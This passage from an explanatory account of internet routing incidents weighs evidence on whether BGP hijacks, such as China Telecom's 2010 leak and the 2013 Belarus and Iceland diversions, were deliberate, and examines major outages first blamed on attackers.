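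Spamhaus' *The NTT network that isn't NTT*, published on 4 December 2026, describes a recent example. Spamhaus compiles lists of addresses that send spam and watches for large blocks that suddenly reappear in the routing tables. From 9 November, a network called AS214432 announced 31 dormant prefixes containing about 150,000 addresses, most of them in two /16s that belong to Siemens. In October, the network's registered name had changed from "ZLIDC" to "NTT-Communications-Corporation", the name of a well-known Japanese carrier with which it had no connection.

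A carrier's full name is unlikely to be entered in a registry by accident, so the change is good evidence that somebody wanted to pass for NTT. It was made shortly before the announcements began. Spamhaus traced the old name to a company incorporated in Britain in 2024, whose website offered services that need large numbers of addresses, which is a plausible motive. However, company records only show who controls a firm on paper, and someone willing to pose as NTT might use another false identity too.

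Unlike Braiins, Spamhaus had no denial of consent. It wrote to Siemens, the network's provider and the carrier Cogent on 12 November, but none had replied by publication. A statement from Siemens that it had not consented would strengthen the case considerably.

Forged letters of consent are stronger evidence than a misleading name, because they show that the sender knew permission was necessary and didn't have it. In October 2018 prosecutors in San Diego charged four employees of Adconion, an advertising company, with taking over dormant address blocks to send spam. The indictment alleged that they had sent a hosting company forged letters in which the registered holders appeared to authorise the use of the addresses. Three of them pleaded guilty to lesser charges in 2022.

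### The 3ve prosecution

The best-known criminal case involving hijacked addresses is an advertising fraud called 3ve. Its operators set up counterfeit websites, used computers to simulate visitors, and collected the fees that advertisers paid for each view. Thousands of views from a few addresses in a data centre would have exposed the fraud, so the operators needed a huge number of addresses that looked unconnected.

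On 27 November 2018, the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI reported in an alert that 3ve had controlled 1.7 million addresses, some through infected home computers and some through BGP hijacks. An indictment unsealed in Brooklyn the same day charged eight men over 3ve and an earlier scheme, Methbot. Prosecutors estimated that 3ve had cost businesses more than $29 million.

The case relied on computer and financial evidence. Warrants allowed the FBI to take over 31 internet domains and collect data from 89 servers, and the authorities seized bank accounts in Switzerland and elsewhere. The charges were wire fraud, computer intrusion, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, none of which requires proof that someone announced a route without permission. The way the fraud used the hijacks shows that they were deliberate. An operator might take over a stranger's addresses by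 mistake, but would not then send fake advertising views through them.

Two of the men charged over 3ve, Sergey Ovsyannikov and Yevgeniy Timchenko, pleaded guilty. Aleksandr Zhukov, who ran Methbot, was convicted by a jury in 2021 and sentenced to ten years. Methbot used leased addresses rather than hijacked ones, falsely registered so that they appeared to belong to home internet customers. The guilty pleas and the conviction are stronger evidence of criminal purpose than a company's incident report, because the defendants could contest the evidence. They don't establish that any particular route was part of the fraud, which an investigator would still have to show from the servers' records.

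### A campaign argued from pattern

No impostor server, missing money or confession has been linked to a series of hijacks against Chinese carriers in 2026. Mingwei Zhang reconstructed the series for BGPKIT from public routing archives and registry records, and argued from the pattern that it was a single campaign.

In the first phase, from 10 June to 7 July, AS402425 and AS198474 announced 13 /24s within blocks held by China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. None of the 13 had a signed record, so origin validation could not reject them. AS402425 announced three of them on 26 days, and the median announcement lasted five and a half minutes. AS198474 announced the other ten on 6 July.

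On 19 July, the announcements began ending with the carriers' own AS numbers, with AS402425 directly in front of them, as though it were the carriers' provider. The first of these announcements covered six China Unicom blocks with about 1.44 million addresses. By 1 August they covered 1,294 China Mobile prefixes. The number then settled at 225, fell to 76 and then to zero after 14 October.

Zhang treats all of this as deliberate. He describes the links between AS402425 and the carriers as invented, and reads the change of method as a move to a technique that origin validation can't detect. At first he searched only for false origins and concluded that the activity had ended on 7 July, but a search of whole paths revealed another three months of it.

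The first phase supports his reading well. One faulty filter would not produce weeks of on-and-off announcements for small pieces of three rival carriers' blocks. The two networks also split one of China Telecom's /22s, with one announcing three of its /24s and the other announcing the fourth, which is hard to explain without coordination. Their disappearance from the Singapore exchanges in the same second on 6 July is weaker evidence of coordination, because AS198474's routes ran through AS402425 and one broken connection would have removed both.

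The second phase is more ambiguous on its own. If AS402425 had bought a connection from China Unicom and forgotten a filter, it would have passed the carrier's routes to its other providers, and the paths would have looked the same. That would be an ordinary Type 1 leak, of a normal size at 1,294 prefixes. Zhang's case for forgery depends on there being no such connection, which is hard for outsiders to establish because links between networks can be private. The best reason to suspect the later paths is that the same network had spent June announcing the carriers' addresses as its own.

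The people behind the two networks and their purpose remain unknown. The archives don't show whether anyone read the diverted traffic, used the addresses to send something, or was only testing what the carriers would accept.

The victim of a different hijack in the same year offered the kind of evidence that might settle such questions. *AS202734 hijacked multiple Chinese Carriers on May 16-17* (2026), a message to the NANOG list, accuses another network of taking 3,948 prefixes over two days. The writer claimed to have that network's configuration file, said that somebody had entered a China Telecom block in it by hand on 1 May, and called this premeditation. If the file is genuine, a person chose the block two weeks in advance, but they may not have meant the route to spread. An operator might add such an entry for internal use, as Pakistan Telecom did with YouTube. The file also came from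 the accuser, so an investigator would want a copy from a neutral source.

### Belarus and Iceland, 2013

In November 2013, Jim Cowie of the monitoring company Renesys reported that somebody had been deliberately diverting traffic and then sending it on to its proper destination. Renesys had counted about 1,500 hijacked address blocks that year and had observed live interception on more than 60 days. The victims included banks, governments and internet telephone companies.

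Cowie described two groups of events. In February, traffic for a changing list of networks began to pass through GlobalOneBel, a provider in Belarus. One traceroute from Guadalajara, Mexico, to Washington went through Moscow and Minsk. The second group began on 31 July, when Opin Kerfi, a small Icelandic company that normally announced three prefixes, announced 597 that belonged to a large American internet telephony provider. More episodes followed over the next few weeks, involving several Icelandic networks that all connected through the national carrier, Síminn. In one, data travelling between two points in Denver crossed the Atlantic and came back.

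The Icelandic operator Opin Kerfi told Renesys that a bug in a supplier's software had caused the problem, that a patch had fixed it, and that it saw no sign of malice. Síminn, also in Iceland, blamed a software fault in its equipment in Montreal. Cowie was sceptical because such a bug would have had to produce what looked like an interception attack many times, with different victims, over several weeks. He also doubted that a single supplier's bug could explain the year's other diversions. He asked for details that would let other operators check whether they had the same bug, but received none that settled the matter.

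The size of the first Icelandic event supports the operators' explanation. A spy with a particular target had little reason to hijack 597 prefixes at once through a company that normally announced three. The delivery of the traffic is also weaker evidence of an attack than it seems, because a network with two providers can send a false route to one and keep the genuine route from the other, so packets pass through it and still arrive. The repetition and the changing victims support Cowie's view, but an intermittent fault in Síminn's equipment could have produced both. For Belarus, there was no similarly detailed public explanation to test.

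RFC 7908, published in 2016, lists both groups of events as Type 5 route leaks. Its types describe mechanisms, not motives, and it cites Cowie's own article as its source for these two groups, so it adds no evidence about intent, in the operators' favor or otherwise.

The dispute was never settled because the supplier did not publicly identify the bug or let others reproduce it, and the operators did not publish their routers' settings and logs from those weeks. Renesys's traceroutes showed where the packets went but not whether anyone had copied them. No victim came forward with evidence of stolen data, though competent eavesdropping would not have left victims any.

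### When missing evidence counts

Finding a fraudulent certificate can all but prove an attack. Finding nothing may mean very little, depending on how likely investigators were to find something if there had been an attack. Let *p* be the probability of an attack before the search, and *d* the chance that the search would uncover outside evidence of a real one. If accidents never produce such evidence, Bayes' rule gives:

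```
                                 p × (1 − d)
P(attack | nothing found) = -----------------------
                             p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)
```

Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% probability that a hijack was an attack, then searches for evidence outside the routing record and finds none. The probability falls to 47% if the search would expose only 10% of attacks, but to about 5% if it would expose 95% of them.

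The value of *d* depends on what an attacker would have wanted and on who looked. The affected network may not even detect the diversion. APNIC's *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025) describes a case in which it took a traceroute to reveal the diversion. Softaculous never saw the diverted requests in its logs. The proof came from the attacker's server, the certificate and the infected machines. An attacker who had only watched unencrypted traffic and passed it on would have left none of this evidence.

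Miners soon notice theft because they stop earning. If a false route had covered a pool's addresses for an hour and every miner had still received the usual rewards, that would be good evidence against theft. The lack of any reported loss from the Icelandic diversions is very weak evidence for a bug over spying, because victims may not notice that they have been spied on.

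## The China Telecom incident of April 2010

For about 18 minutes on 8 April 2010, a network run by China Telecom, a state-controlled carrier, announced itself as the origin of tens of thousands of prefixes. Most belonged to other organizations, including the US Senate and the Defense Department. People argued for years about what happened, in large part because spying that its victims can't detect is hard to rule out.

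### Eighteen minutes

The false routes came from AS23724, one of China Telecom's data centres. It normally originated about 40 prefixes, according to a BGPmon figure cited by the technology magazine eWEEK. At 15:54 UTC, just before midnight in Beijing, AS23724 began to originate a large part of the world's routing table. It passed the routes to AS4134, China Telecom's backbone, which offered them to other carriers with paths ending "4134 23724 23724". *A Chinese ISP Momentarily Hijacks the Internet (Again)* (2010), a Computerworld story, reported the next day that AT&T, Level3 and Deutsche Telekom were among the carriers that accepted some of the routes. Every path named the wrong origin, so these were misoriginations, as in the AS7007 incident.

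Published counts of the prefixes differ by a factor of three. Thomas (2010), in *AS23724 oops*, a message to NANOG from the security group Team Cymru, counted 15,210 with exactly the path ending given above. An engineer at Renesys counted 31,847, and the Computerworld story gave a range of 32,000 to 37,000. Toonk (2010), BGPmon's founder, recalled finding about 37,000 in *Chinese BGP hijack, putting things into perspective*. A later academic study used about 50,000.

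Counts of the affected prefixes differ mainly because collectors recorded a false route only where a router had preferred it to the genuine one, so people who could see more routers found more prefixes. Even a single study can produce two totals. In one comparison, the academic researchers described 9,082 prefixes as 21% of the list, which implies a list of about 43,000.

### How 15% of destinations became 15% of traffic

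The incident became famous in November 2010, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described it in its *2010 Report to Congress*. The Commission wrote that servers around the world had adopted China Telecom's paths, sending "all traffic to about 15 percent of the Internet's destinations" through China.

A "destination" here is a prefix, and prefixes carry very unequal amounts of traffic. One /24 may hold a popular video site and another a small office. Many networks also hear a false route and ignore it because they have a better one. Suppose a hijacker claims 15% of all prefixes, those prefixes attract 5% of the world's traffic, and networks sending a fiftieth of that traffic prefer the false routes. The hijacker then receives 0.1% of the world's traffic. (These figures are invented.)

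The Commission's endnote cites a briefing by Dmitri Alperovitch, head of threat research at the security company McAfee, and an interview with an unnamed person. McAfee wrote of "15 percent of the world's Internet routes", according to Dark Reading's *For 18 minutes, world's Internet traffic was in China's hands* (2010), though it added that a "significant portion" of traffic had gone through China. The magazine National Defense, which had interviewed Alperovitch, changed routes to traffic, stating that China Telecom had "hijacked 15 percent of the world's Internet traffic" (quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Cyber Experts Have Proof That China Has Hijacked U.S.-Based Internet Traffic*). The magazine's article appeared before the Commission released its report on 17 November, so the error didn't begin with reporters misreading the report.

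After the release, news reports merged the two versions. Engadget's *China Telecom re-routes 15% of the world's Internet traffic* (2010) attributed the traffic figure to the congressional panel. The New York Times, in a passage reproduced by China Digital Times, also wrote of up to 15% of the world's web traffic. The Commission had made the mistake easy by introducing the incident as the hijacking of "massive volumes" of traffic and citing BGPmon, which had counted only prefixes. Few readers probably noticed the Commission's footnote acknowledging that an earlier incident, described by Renesys in 2005, had affected much more traffic.

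Nobody has explained where the 15% figure came from. The routing table held about 340,000 prefixes, so BGPmon's count of 37,000 would be 11%. McAfee may have had a count of about 50,000, which would be 14.7%.

### Measuring the traffic

Craig Labovitz, chief scientist at the network security company Arbor Networks, measured the traffic using data that 80 carriers shared with Arbor. In *China Hijacks 15% of Internet Traffic* (2010), he plotted the highest five-minute volume of traffic going to AS23724 for each day in April, and 8 April barely stood out. He estimated that the diversion never exceeded a few gigabits per second. He wrote that 1 to 3 gigabits out of 80 to 100 terabits was "much closer to 0.015%" than to 15%.

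His own figures give an even smaller share:

```
Low:   1 Gbps / 100,000 Gbps = 0.001%
High:  3 Gbps /  80,000 Gbps = 0.004% (rounded)
```

A share of 0.015% would have been 12 to 15 gigabits. The error hardly affects the dispute, because the press figure was at least a thousand times too high either way.

The method could have missed a modest diversion, because the 80 carriers are only a sample and a little extra traffic at a quiet hour doesn't change the daily maximum. But 15% of the internet's traffic would have been at least 12 terabits per second, enough to raise the maximum even at a quiet hour.

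Labovitz exaggerated when he told eWEEK that "no one in Europe actually got diverted". Renesys had recorded a traceroute from London at 16:03 UTC that passed through three China Telecom routers before reaching Verizon in the United States. The trip took about 525 milliseconds instead of the usual 110 or less. In *FUD* (Poortinga, 2010), a NANOG thread whose title stands for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", Randy Bush complained that Renesys was inferring traffic from routes without measuring any. Another participant replied that the traceroute proved some traffic had crossed China, though not how much.

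The low volume is poor evidence about motive. A spy after one ministry's email would have needed very little traffic.

### What the Commission and McAfee concluded about intent

The Commission was more careful about motive than about scale. It wrote, "Evidence related to this incident does not clearly indicate whether it was perpetrated intentionally." It had no way to determine what, if anything, Chinese firms had done with the data, but it listed what they could have done, including watching particular users and sending them to counterfeit sites. A hijack does make these actions possible, but so would an accident of the same size.

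Alperovitch had sounded more suspicious. *Experts* (2010), a blog post quoting the National Defense article, reports that he described a list of preselected military, intelligence and civilian networks and asked, "Why would you keep that list?" Days later he complained that National Defense and others had misinterpreted him. According to *Schwartz On Security*, he said, "There is absolutely no proof that this was an intentional attack," and added that most hijacks are accidents.

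### The case for an accident

Alperovitch's question makes sense only if somebody chose the prefixes, and the list is good reason to doubt that. Thomas found that the prefixes were almost sequential, running from addresses beginning with 8 to addresses beginning with 222 with only a few gaps. Within hours of the incident, he leaned towards a "big oops". A router that exports every route in its table would produce such a list, whereas an attacker would have had to choose some prefixes from across the whole range.

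Toonk's figures show who the victims were. The last line of the table combines his count with the size of the routing table.

| Registered in | Prefixes hijacked | All prefixes | Share hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,547 | 128,471 | 8.2% |
| China | 10,298 | 12,346 | 83.4% |
| Whole world | About 37,000 | About 340,000 | 11% |

"If this attack were intentional, why would they hijack their own space?" Toonk asked. The question is fair, although an attacker might have done so to create an alibi. Subtracting the American and Chinese prefixes from the table's totals leaves about 16,000 hijacked out of 199,000 in the rest of the world, or 8.1%. American prefixes were therefore hijacked at almost exactly the same rate as those of other foreign countries.

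At that rate, some sensitive networks were bound to be included. Toonk's partial list of American government victims includes military research networks, eight Senate prefixes, the New York police and a Texas state agency. Prefixes from one network tend to reach a distant router by the same path, so a leak is likely to include many of them or none. The eight Senate prefixes are therefore weaker evidence of targeting than they would be if each had an independent 8% chance of inclusion. To show that somebody had targeted the government, an investigator would need to find that the leak included clearly more than 8% of government prefixes, after allowing for this clustering.

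Most large leaks preserve the original paths, but AS23724 had replaced them with its own number. This fits an accident less well, and McPherson (2010), then Arbor's chief security officer, thought it enough to "raise an eyebrow" in *China prefix hijack*. It justifies a closer look, but MAI's router had also stripped the paths from tens of thousands of routes in 1997, apparently by mistake.

The short duration is weak evidence for an accident. According to IT World Canada's *China Internet ‘hijack’ overblown, says researcher*, in April BGPmon cited the duration and the number of prefixes as reasons to think the hijack was unintentional. An engineer could plausibly notice and undo such an error in eighteen minutes, but that is also long enough to copy a good deal of email. The repetition of AS23724 in the path slightly favors an accident, but it is much weaker evidence than CANTV's heavy prepending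 in the Venezuelan case.

### Testing the list against the public archives

Hiran, Carlsson and Gill (2013) made the fullest study of the incident, *Characterizing Large-scale Routing Anomalies*, to see how much outsiders could learn from public data alone. They used the announcements from RouteViews and traceroutes from iPlane, a research project that measured paths across the internet. They asked whether the announced prefixes came disproportionately from any country, whether they included more-specific prefixes, and how intercepted traffic could have reached its destination.

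The researchers first tested whether the mix of countries on the list matched that of the whole routing table, as it should if a Chinese router had simply leaked part of its table. They judged the two similar, though the list had more prefixes from Asia and the Pacific and fewer American ones than the global shares would predict. "Similar" overstates the match, because BGPmon found five-sixths of China's prefixes on the list. The excess of Chinese prefixes still fits a leak from a router inside China, which might well hold most domestic routes and only some foreign ones.

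The second test matters more, because an attacker who wanted a particular victim's traffic would have had good reason to announce a more-specific prefix. The researchers found 9,082 prefixes that were more specific than any already seen by the six RouteViews monitors they used. About 95% of these were China Telecom's own, presumably internal routes leaked with the rest. Excluding the three networks with the most such prefixes left 86, fewer than 1% of the total. For nearly all foreign victims, then, China Telecom's route was no more specific than the genuine one, so routers did not automatically prefer it, and many networks ignored it.

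Even so, 44 neighbouring networks chose China Telecom for at least some prefixes, according to Gill's (2012) summary of the study, *Characterizing Large-scale Routing Anomalies*. Australia's academic network did so for 32,599 prefixes and Deutsche Telekom for 13,970. These counts are hard to reconcile with BGPmon's estimate that only about 10% of the prefixes spread outside China, unless BGPmon applied a stricter test. Some of the prefixes were Chinese, so traffic for them would have gone to China anyway.

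### Why some packets still arrived

In most large routing accidents, traffic gets no further than the network that made the mistake. In this incident, some of the packets that entered China Telecom's network still reached their intended destinations, which several operators found sinister. Brett Watson wrote in the NANOG thread that he couldn't imagine how a typing error could announce the prefixes, get them past the filters and also send the traffic to a router that still had the real routes.

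Hiran and colleagues showed how this could happen without a plan. It required one neighbour of China Telecom to believe the false route and another to reject it. They illustrate this with a prefix belonging to Verizon Wireless:

```
False route AT&T believed:   AT&T - China Telecom - data centre
Path the packets took:       AT&T - China Telecom - Level 3 - Verizon - Verizon Wireless
```

AT&T preferred the false route because it was shorter, with three entries against four by Gill's count. Level 3 also received the false route, but Verizon was a paying customer, so Level 3 kept Verizon's route and continued to offer it to China Telecom. China Telecom's backbone was large enough that its routers could use different routes to the same destination. A packet from AT&T that reached a router still using Level 3's route would leave China and arrive safely, but late. Renesys's traceroute from London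 followed the same pattern, going from China Telecom to Level 3 and then to Verizon.

The researchers found 357 traceroutes in which a packet took such a detour and the target replied. They then worked out why the neighbour that carried the packet onward had not used the route China Telecom announced. In 193 cases (54%) the neighbour had a shorter path, in 139 (39%) it had a path through a customer, and in 18 (5%) it had an equally good path. Only seven cases did not fit these ordinary routing rules.

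James Hess had given Watson much the same answer, less formally, suggesting that several mistakes made months or years apart might have combined. The traceroutes support him by showing that the packets could have been delivered without anyone planning it. They don't rule out a plan, because an engineer who wanted to intercept traffic would have relied on the same difference in routes between neighbouring networks. The delivery of the packets is therefore fairly neutral evidence about intent. Hiran and colleagues concluded that the incident was probably a leak of existing routes, and noted in their slides that the study "does not rule out malicious intent".

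### Could the flood have hidden a target?

The most interesting argument for suspicion came from McPherson, who told a reporter in April that the tens of thousands of bad routes might have been cover for a single targeted attack, according to Computerwoche's *A Chinese ISP momentarily hijacks the Internet*. The Commission repeated the idea but wrote that he had "explained" that the volume could have been intended as concealment, which makes his speculation sound more certain than it was. His colleague Labovitz mentioned both a smokescreen and a typing error in a configuration file as possible explanations.

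The suggestion is a problem because it would also explain most of the evidence for an accident. The sequential list, the Chinese victims and the ordinary rate of American ones count against an attacker who picked only useful prefixes, but not against one who leaked a whole table to hide the useful ones. If the imitation were perfect, the list would be equally likely under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule it would not change their relative odds.

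Those starting odds favour an accident, because engineers had leaked large parts of the routing table by mistake before and an attacker had little to gain from imitating such a leak. Announcing one prefix for a few minutes might have gone unnoticed, whereas these announcements set off alarms around the world at once and ended up in a report to Congress. An attacker would also have had to compete with genuine routes that many networks preferred. The benefit would have been the ability to call the incident a mistake. That could appeal to a state-controlled carrier that expected monitors to notice even a small hijack, but the drawbacks seem large by comparison.

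The general claim that the incident had a hidden target may be impossible to refute, but a claim about a particular target is easier to test.

An investigator could check which networks preferred the false route for the supposed target's prefix. If no network that normally exchanged traffic with the target preferred that route, there was no traffic to intercept. The 86 foreign more-specific prefixes would be the natural ones to check first. The archives alone can't fully rule out interception for any prefix.

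An investigator could next check the target's own records, where a detour through China should show up as a jump in response times, like the one Renesys saw from London. *Chinese BGP incident*, a post on the ipSpace blog, adds that China Telecom probably saw only one direction of most conversations, because the replies would have travelled by their usual route. To see both directions, it would have had to insert a machine that posed as the user, and the victim's web server would then have logged a surge of visits from Chinese addresses. Logs without such a surge would be evidence against that kind of attack, but not against silent copying of the traffic.

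The router settings at AS23724 would be the best evidence. If one faulty export rule reproduced the whole list of prefixes, including the sensitive ones, there would be no need to suppose a hidden target. A prefix entered by hand, or a genuine more-specific route absent from ordinary routing tables, would suggest deliberate targeting. China Telecom's public response did not supply this evidence. eWEEK reported that the company called the accusations "groundless" and said it had "never done such an act". Toonk wondered what exactly it was denying, since the archives plainly show the hijack.

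Finding an odd route among the thousands wouldn't show whether the incident was an attack either. *A Study of Prefix Hijacking and Interception in the Internet*, which predates the incident, describes a search for real interceptions that found a few anomalies. These might have been attacks, but legitimate arrangements could have produced all of them.

### Later accusations against China Telecom

The debate resumed in October 2018, when Chris Demchak of the US Naval War College and Yuval Shavitt of Tel Aviv University published a paper in the journal Military Cyber Affairs. They argued that China Telecom was using its ten points of presence in North America, where it connects to other networks, to selectively divert traffic through China and copy it. This accusation was stronger than any in the Commission's report, and they based it on incidents that lasted longer than the one in April 2010.

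*China's Maxim*, a NANOG discussion with the same title as the paper, lists the four cases: traffic from Canada to Korea in 2016, from the United States to Italy that October, from Scandinavia to Japan in April and May 2017, and from Italy to Thailand between April and July 2017. Diversions lasting weeks are harder to dismiss as quickly corrected mistakes, although harmless typing errors have lasted as long.

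Tore Anderson, a network engineer, checked the Scandinavian case in the RouteViews archive for a Norwegian journalist. He found that a Korean provider, SK Broadband, had been leaking routes to China Telecom, including routes it had learned from Verizon. China Telecom passed them to Telia, a carrier whose home market is Scandinavia. Anderson's finding confirms that the false path existed but places its source in Korea. Like PCCW in the YouTube incident, China Telecom accepted routes it should have filtered. The diversion was a Chinese operation only if China Telecom arranged the Korean leak or knowingly exploited it, and whether it did can't be determined from the path.

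Madory replied to the paper on 5 November. He confirmed that China Telecom had misdirected traffic in recent years, some of it out of the United States, and wrote that he had "expended a great deal of effort to stop it in 2017". The Coalition for Prosperous America's *Experts Say China Telecom Diverted US Internet Traffic Through China* presented his reply alongside Demchak and Shavitt's claims as though they made a single case. Madory is a strong witness to the diversions because he tracked them and tried to stop them. In the statement the coalition quoted, he did not say whether anyone at China Telecom intended them.

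Before that month's G20 meeting, the US Trade Representative cited the paper in a trade dispute as evidence of China's bad conduct, according to the Internet Governance Project's *The folly of treating routing hijacks as a national security problem* (2018). The project praised the paper as an introduction to how hijacks work but criticised it for encouraging governments to treat internet routing as a national security issue.

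American regulators later took up the routing incidents too. In April 2020 the Justice Department and other agencies asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to revoke the authorisations under which China Telecom's American subsidiary operated. Among other reasons, they said its operations gave Chinese state actors opportunities to misroute American communications, and they accused the company of misleading officials about where it stored its US records. The FCC revoked the authorisations in October 2021, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in December 2022.

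When the FCC proposed new rules on routing security in 2024, it repeated a statement by the Defense and Justice Departments that China Telecom had used weaknesses in BGP to misroute American traffic at least six times. The word "used" implies intent, which the number of incidents can't establish, though six diversions are good evidence that the company's filters were poor or that it tolerated the results. Whether the diversions were deliberate mattered less in the decision about the company's US authorisations than it would have in a criminal trial, because the agencies were mainly worried about what a carrier under Beijing's control could do next.

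## Large outages first blamed on attackers

A misdirected route leaves a trace in public archives, but when a service stops, outsiders may see only an error page. Only the operator can see the logs and settings that would explain the failure, and its engineers may need hours to understand them. Meanwhile, outsiders often guess that the cause is an attack. In each of these seven cases, it turned out to be a fault.

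| Outage | Why people suspected an attack | Cause | Evidence that decided it | Operator's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy, September 2012 | A Twitter user claimed responsibility | Corrupted router tables | The company's own investigation | Next day |
| Facebook, October 2021 | It coincided with a scandal and a rumour of stolen data | A faulty maintenance command | Company records and routing archives | Same day |
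| AT&T, February 2024 | Phones failed across the United States | Misconfigured equipment | Records and interviews that a regulator obtained | Same day |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Computers crashed around the world at once | A faulty software update | The faulty file on customers' machines | About six hours |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | The whole peninsula lost power in seconds | Excessive voltage on the grid | Voltage records and checks of control systems | Next day |
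| Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1, July 2025 | Another network announced the same prefix | A configuration error | The order of events | Next day |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Errors came and went, and a separate status page failed | An oversized file | Service returned with an older file | Same day |

### Claims, coincidences and recent changes

GoDaddy, an American company that registers domain names and hosts websites, had an outage of about six hours on 10 September 2012. While its customers' sites were down, a Twitter user called Anonymous Own3r claimed to have attacked the company, and news reports repeated the claim. The next day GoDaddy's interim chief executive, Scott Wagner, denied there had been a hack or a denial-of-service attack. He blamed internal network events that had corrupted data tables in its routers.

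The claim was weak evidence because anyone who noticed the outage could have made it. It would have been stronger with something only the culprit would know, such as a warning posted beforehand or a detail that later turned up in GoDaddy's logs. Wagner's statement also gave little technical detail, and a hosting company has an interest in denying a break-in. But his account is more believable because he admitted an embarrassing failure when he could have blamed an anonymous attacker.

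Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours on 4 October 2021, and other news about the company led people to suspect an attack. The evening before, a former employee, Frances Haugen, had accused Facebook on American television of putting profit before safety. A story also spread that someone was selling data on 1.5 billion of its users. Routing archives showed that Facebook's own network had withdrawn the routes to its name servers, which ruled out an ordinary hijack but not an intruder or an angry employee with access to the routers.

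Facebook's engineers explained the withdrawals in detail the next day. During maintenance, somebody had issued a command to check the capacity of the backbone that links the company's data centres, but it disconnected the whole backbone. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The name servers then withdrew their own routes, as Facebook had programmed them to do when they lost contact with the data centres.

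AT&T's mobile network failed across the United States early on 22 February 2024, and the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security investigated whether it had been attacked. AT&T said that evening that it had made a mistake while expanding the network. The FCC investigated too, and its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* confirmed AT&T's explanation five months later. According to Fierce Network's *FCC says this is what caused AT&T's big outage in February*, AT&T made the faulty change at 2:42 a.m., and the outage began three minutes later.

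Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T’s February outage, impact on FirstNet* quotes the FCC's explanation. The new equipment's configuration did not follow AT&T's procedures, which required colleagues to review it, and nobody caught the error. Other equipment spread the error, and an automatic response shut down all connections. AT&T reversed the change in close to two hours, but the FCC found that full recovery took at least 12 because the number of phones trying to register again overwhelmed the registration systems. From outside, such a surge can look very much like a denial-of-service attack.

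FCC staff analysed AT&T's outage reports and written answers, and interviewed its employees. All of this evidence came from the company, but misleading a regulator is riskier than misleading the press.

In a later notice to the industry, the FCC warned that recent outage data showed the need to prepare carefully for changes to working networks. A change made minutes before an outage may have caused it, but large networks change constantly, so reversing the change is a better test than timing alone. If service returns, the change was probably the cause, but that doesn't establish who made it or why.

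### CrowdStrike and the Iberian blackout

CrowdStrike sells software that protects computers from intruders. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. The update required the software to compare 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing value from memory it wasn't allowed to use, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, publicly ruled out a cyberattack a few hours later.

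This was the easiest of the seven cases for outsiders to check. Every affected customer had a copy of the faulty file, so independent researchers could examine it and the crash records without relying on CrowdStrike. Customers could also delete the file and see their machines start normally.

The Iberian blackout was much harder to investigate. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, and Juan Manuel Moreno, the president of Andalusia, suggested that only a cyberattack could explain a failure on that scale. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said the next day that it had found no intrusion into its control systems. A Spanish judge nevertheless opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. On 17 June, 50 days after the blackout, the government reported that excessive voltage had caused one power plant after another to disconnect, and that it had found no evidence of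 a cyberattack.

The government needed longer because investigators had to combine measurements from the many companies that ran the equipment involved and check those companies' computer systems. Ruling out an attack did not settle who was to blame. Red Eléctrica accused power plants of failing to control the voltage, and the plants' owners accused Red Eléctrica of scheduling too few plants able to do so.

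### Why Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack

Cloudflare handles traffic between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and forwarding the remaining requests. On 18 November 2025 much of that traffic began to fail, and the company's engineers suspected a very large DDoS attack. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025), published the same day, describes both the fault and the mistaken diagnosis.

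The fault began with Bot Management, a Cloudflare product that estimates whether a person or a program sent each request. A machine-learning model bases the estimate on a list of traits, called features. Every five minutes a database query compiles the list, and Cloudflare quickly sends the resulting file to every machine in its network because attackers keep changing their methods.

The failure had four steps:

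1. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions in the database. Accounts could now see details of the underlying tables as well as the combined tables they normally used.
2. The query asked for the columns of a table with a certain name, without specifying which database it meant. It now found the same columns in two places and put duplicates in the file.
3. The program that read the file allowed for at most 200 features. The new file exceeded that limit.
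4. Nobody had written instructions for handling this error, so the program crashed and visitors saw an error page.

The figures in this account are not quite consistent. Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size and that it normally used about 60 features, but twice 60 is only 120. Either the list more than tripled or one of the figures is imprecise. The explanation is still convincing because restoring an older file ended most of the errors.

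The network kept recovering, which was the most confusing symptom because most internal faults persist until somebody fixes them, whereas an attacker can stop and start. Engineers were updating the database gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. With a third of the database updated, for example, each new file would have had a one-in-three chance of being bad. A good file could restore service for five minutes before a bad one broke it again. Once engineers had updated the whole database, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

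Cloudflare's status page, where it tells customers about problems, also went down. Another company hosted the page and it did not depend on Cloudflare's network, so some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both. Cloudflare later called the page's failure a coincidence but didn't explain it. A large outage sends many customers to a status page, so the extra traffic may have brought the page down without any attacker.

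The early symptoms also resembled an overload. Engineers first noticed high traffic and errors in Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on, and tried to redirect traffic and limit accounts. Responses were slow partly because Cloudflare's debugging tools used a lot of computing power to add details to each error report.

An attack seemed even more likely because a network of hijacked devices called Aisuru had recently been launching very large DDoS attacks, and engineers in the internal chat worried that this was another. It was sensible to suspect an attack first, since a single attack would have explained the interruptions, the overload and the broken status page, which in fact had separate causes.

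Some evidence suggested from the start that the outage was not an attack. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that measures internet services from outside, saw error responses that indicated a failure in the servers' processing rather than in network connections. An attack that floods the connections usually causes lost packets and timeouts. But an attack that overloads servers with ordinary-looking requests can also produce errors, so the measurements could not rule out every kind of attack.

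The regular timing might have been a better clue. If the errors started and stopped only when a new file went out, an engineer could have looked for a job that ran every five minutes. An attacker could also use a timer, but its schedule would be unlikely to match Cloudflare's.

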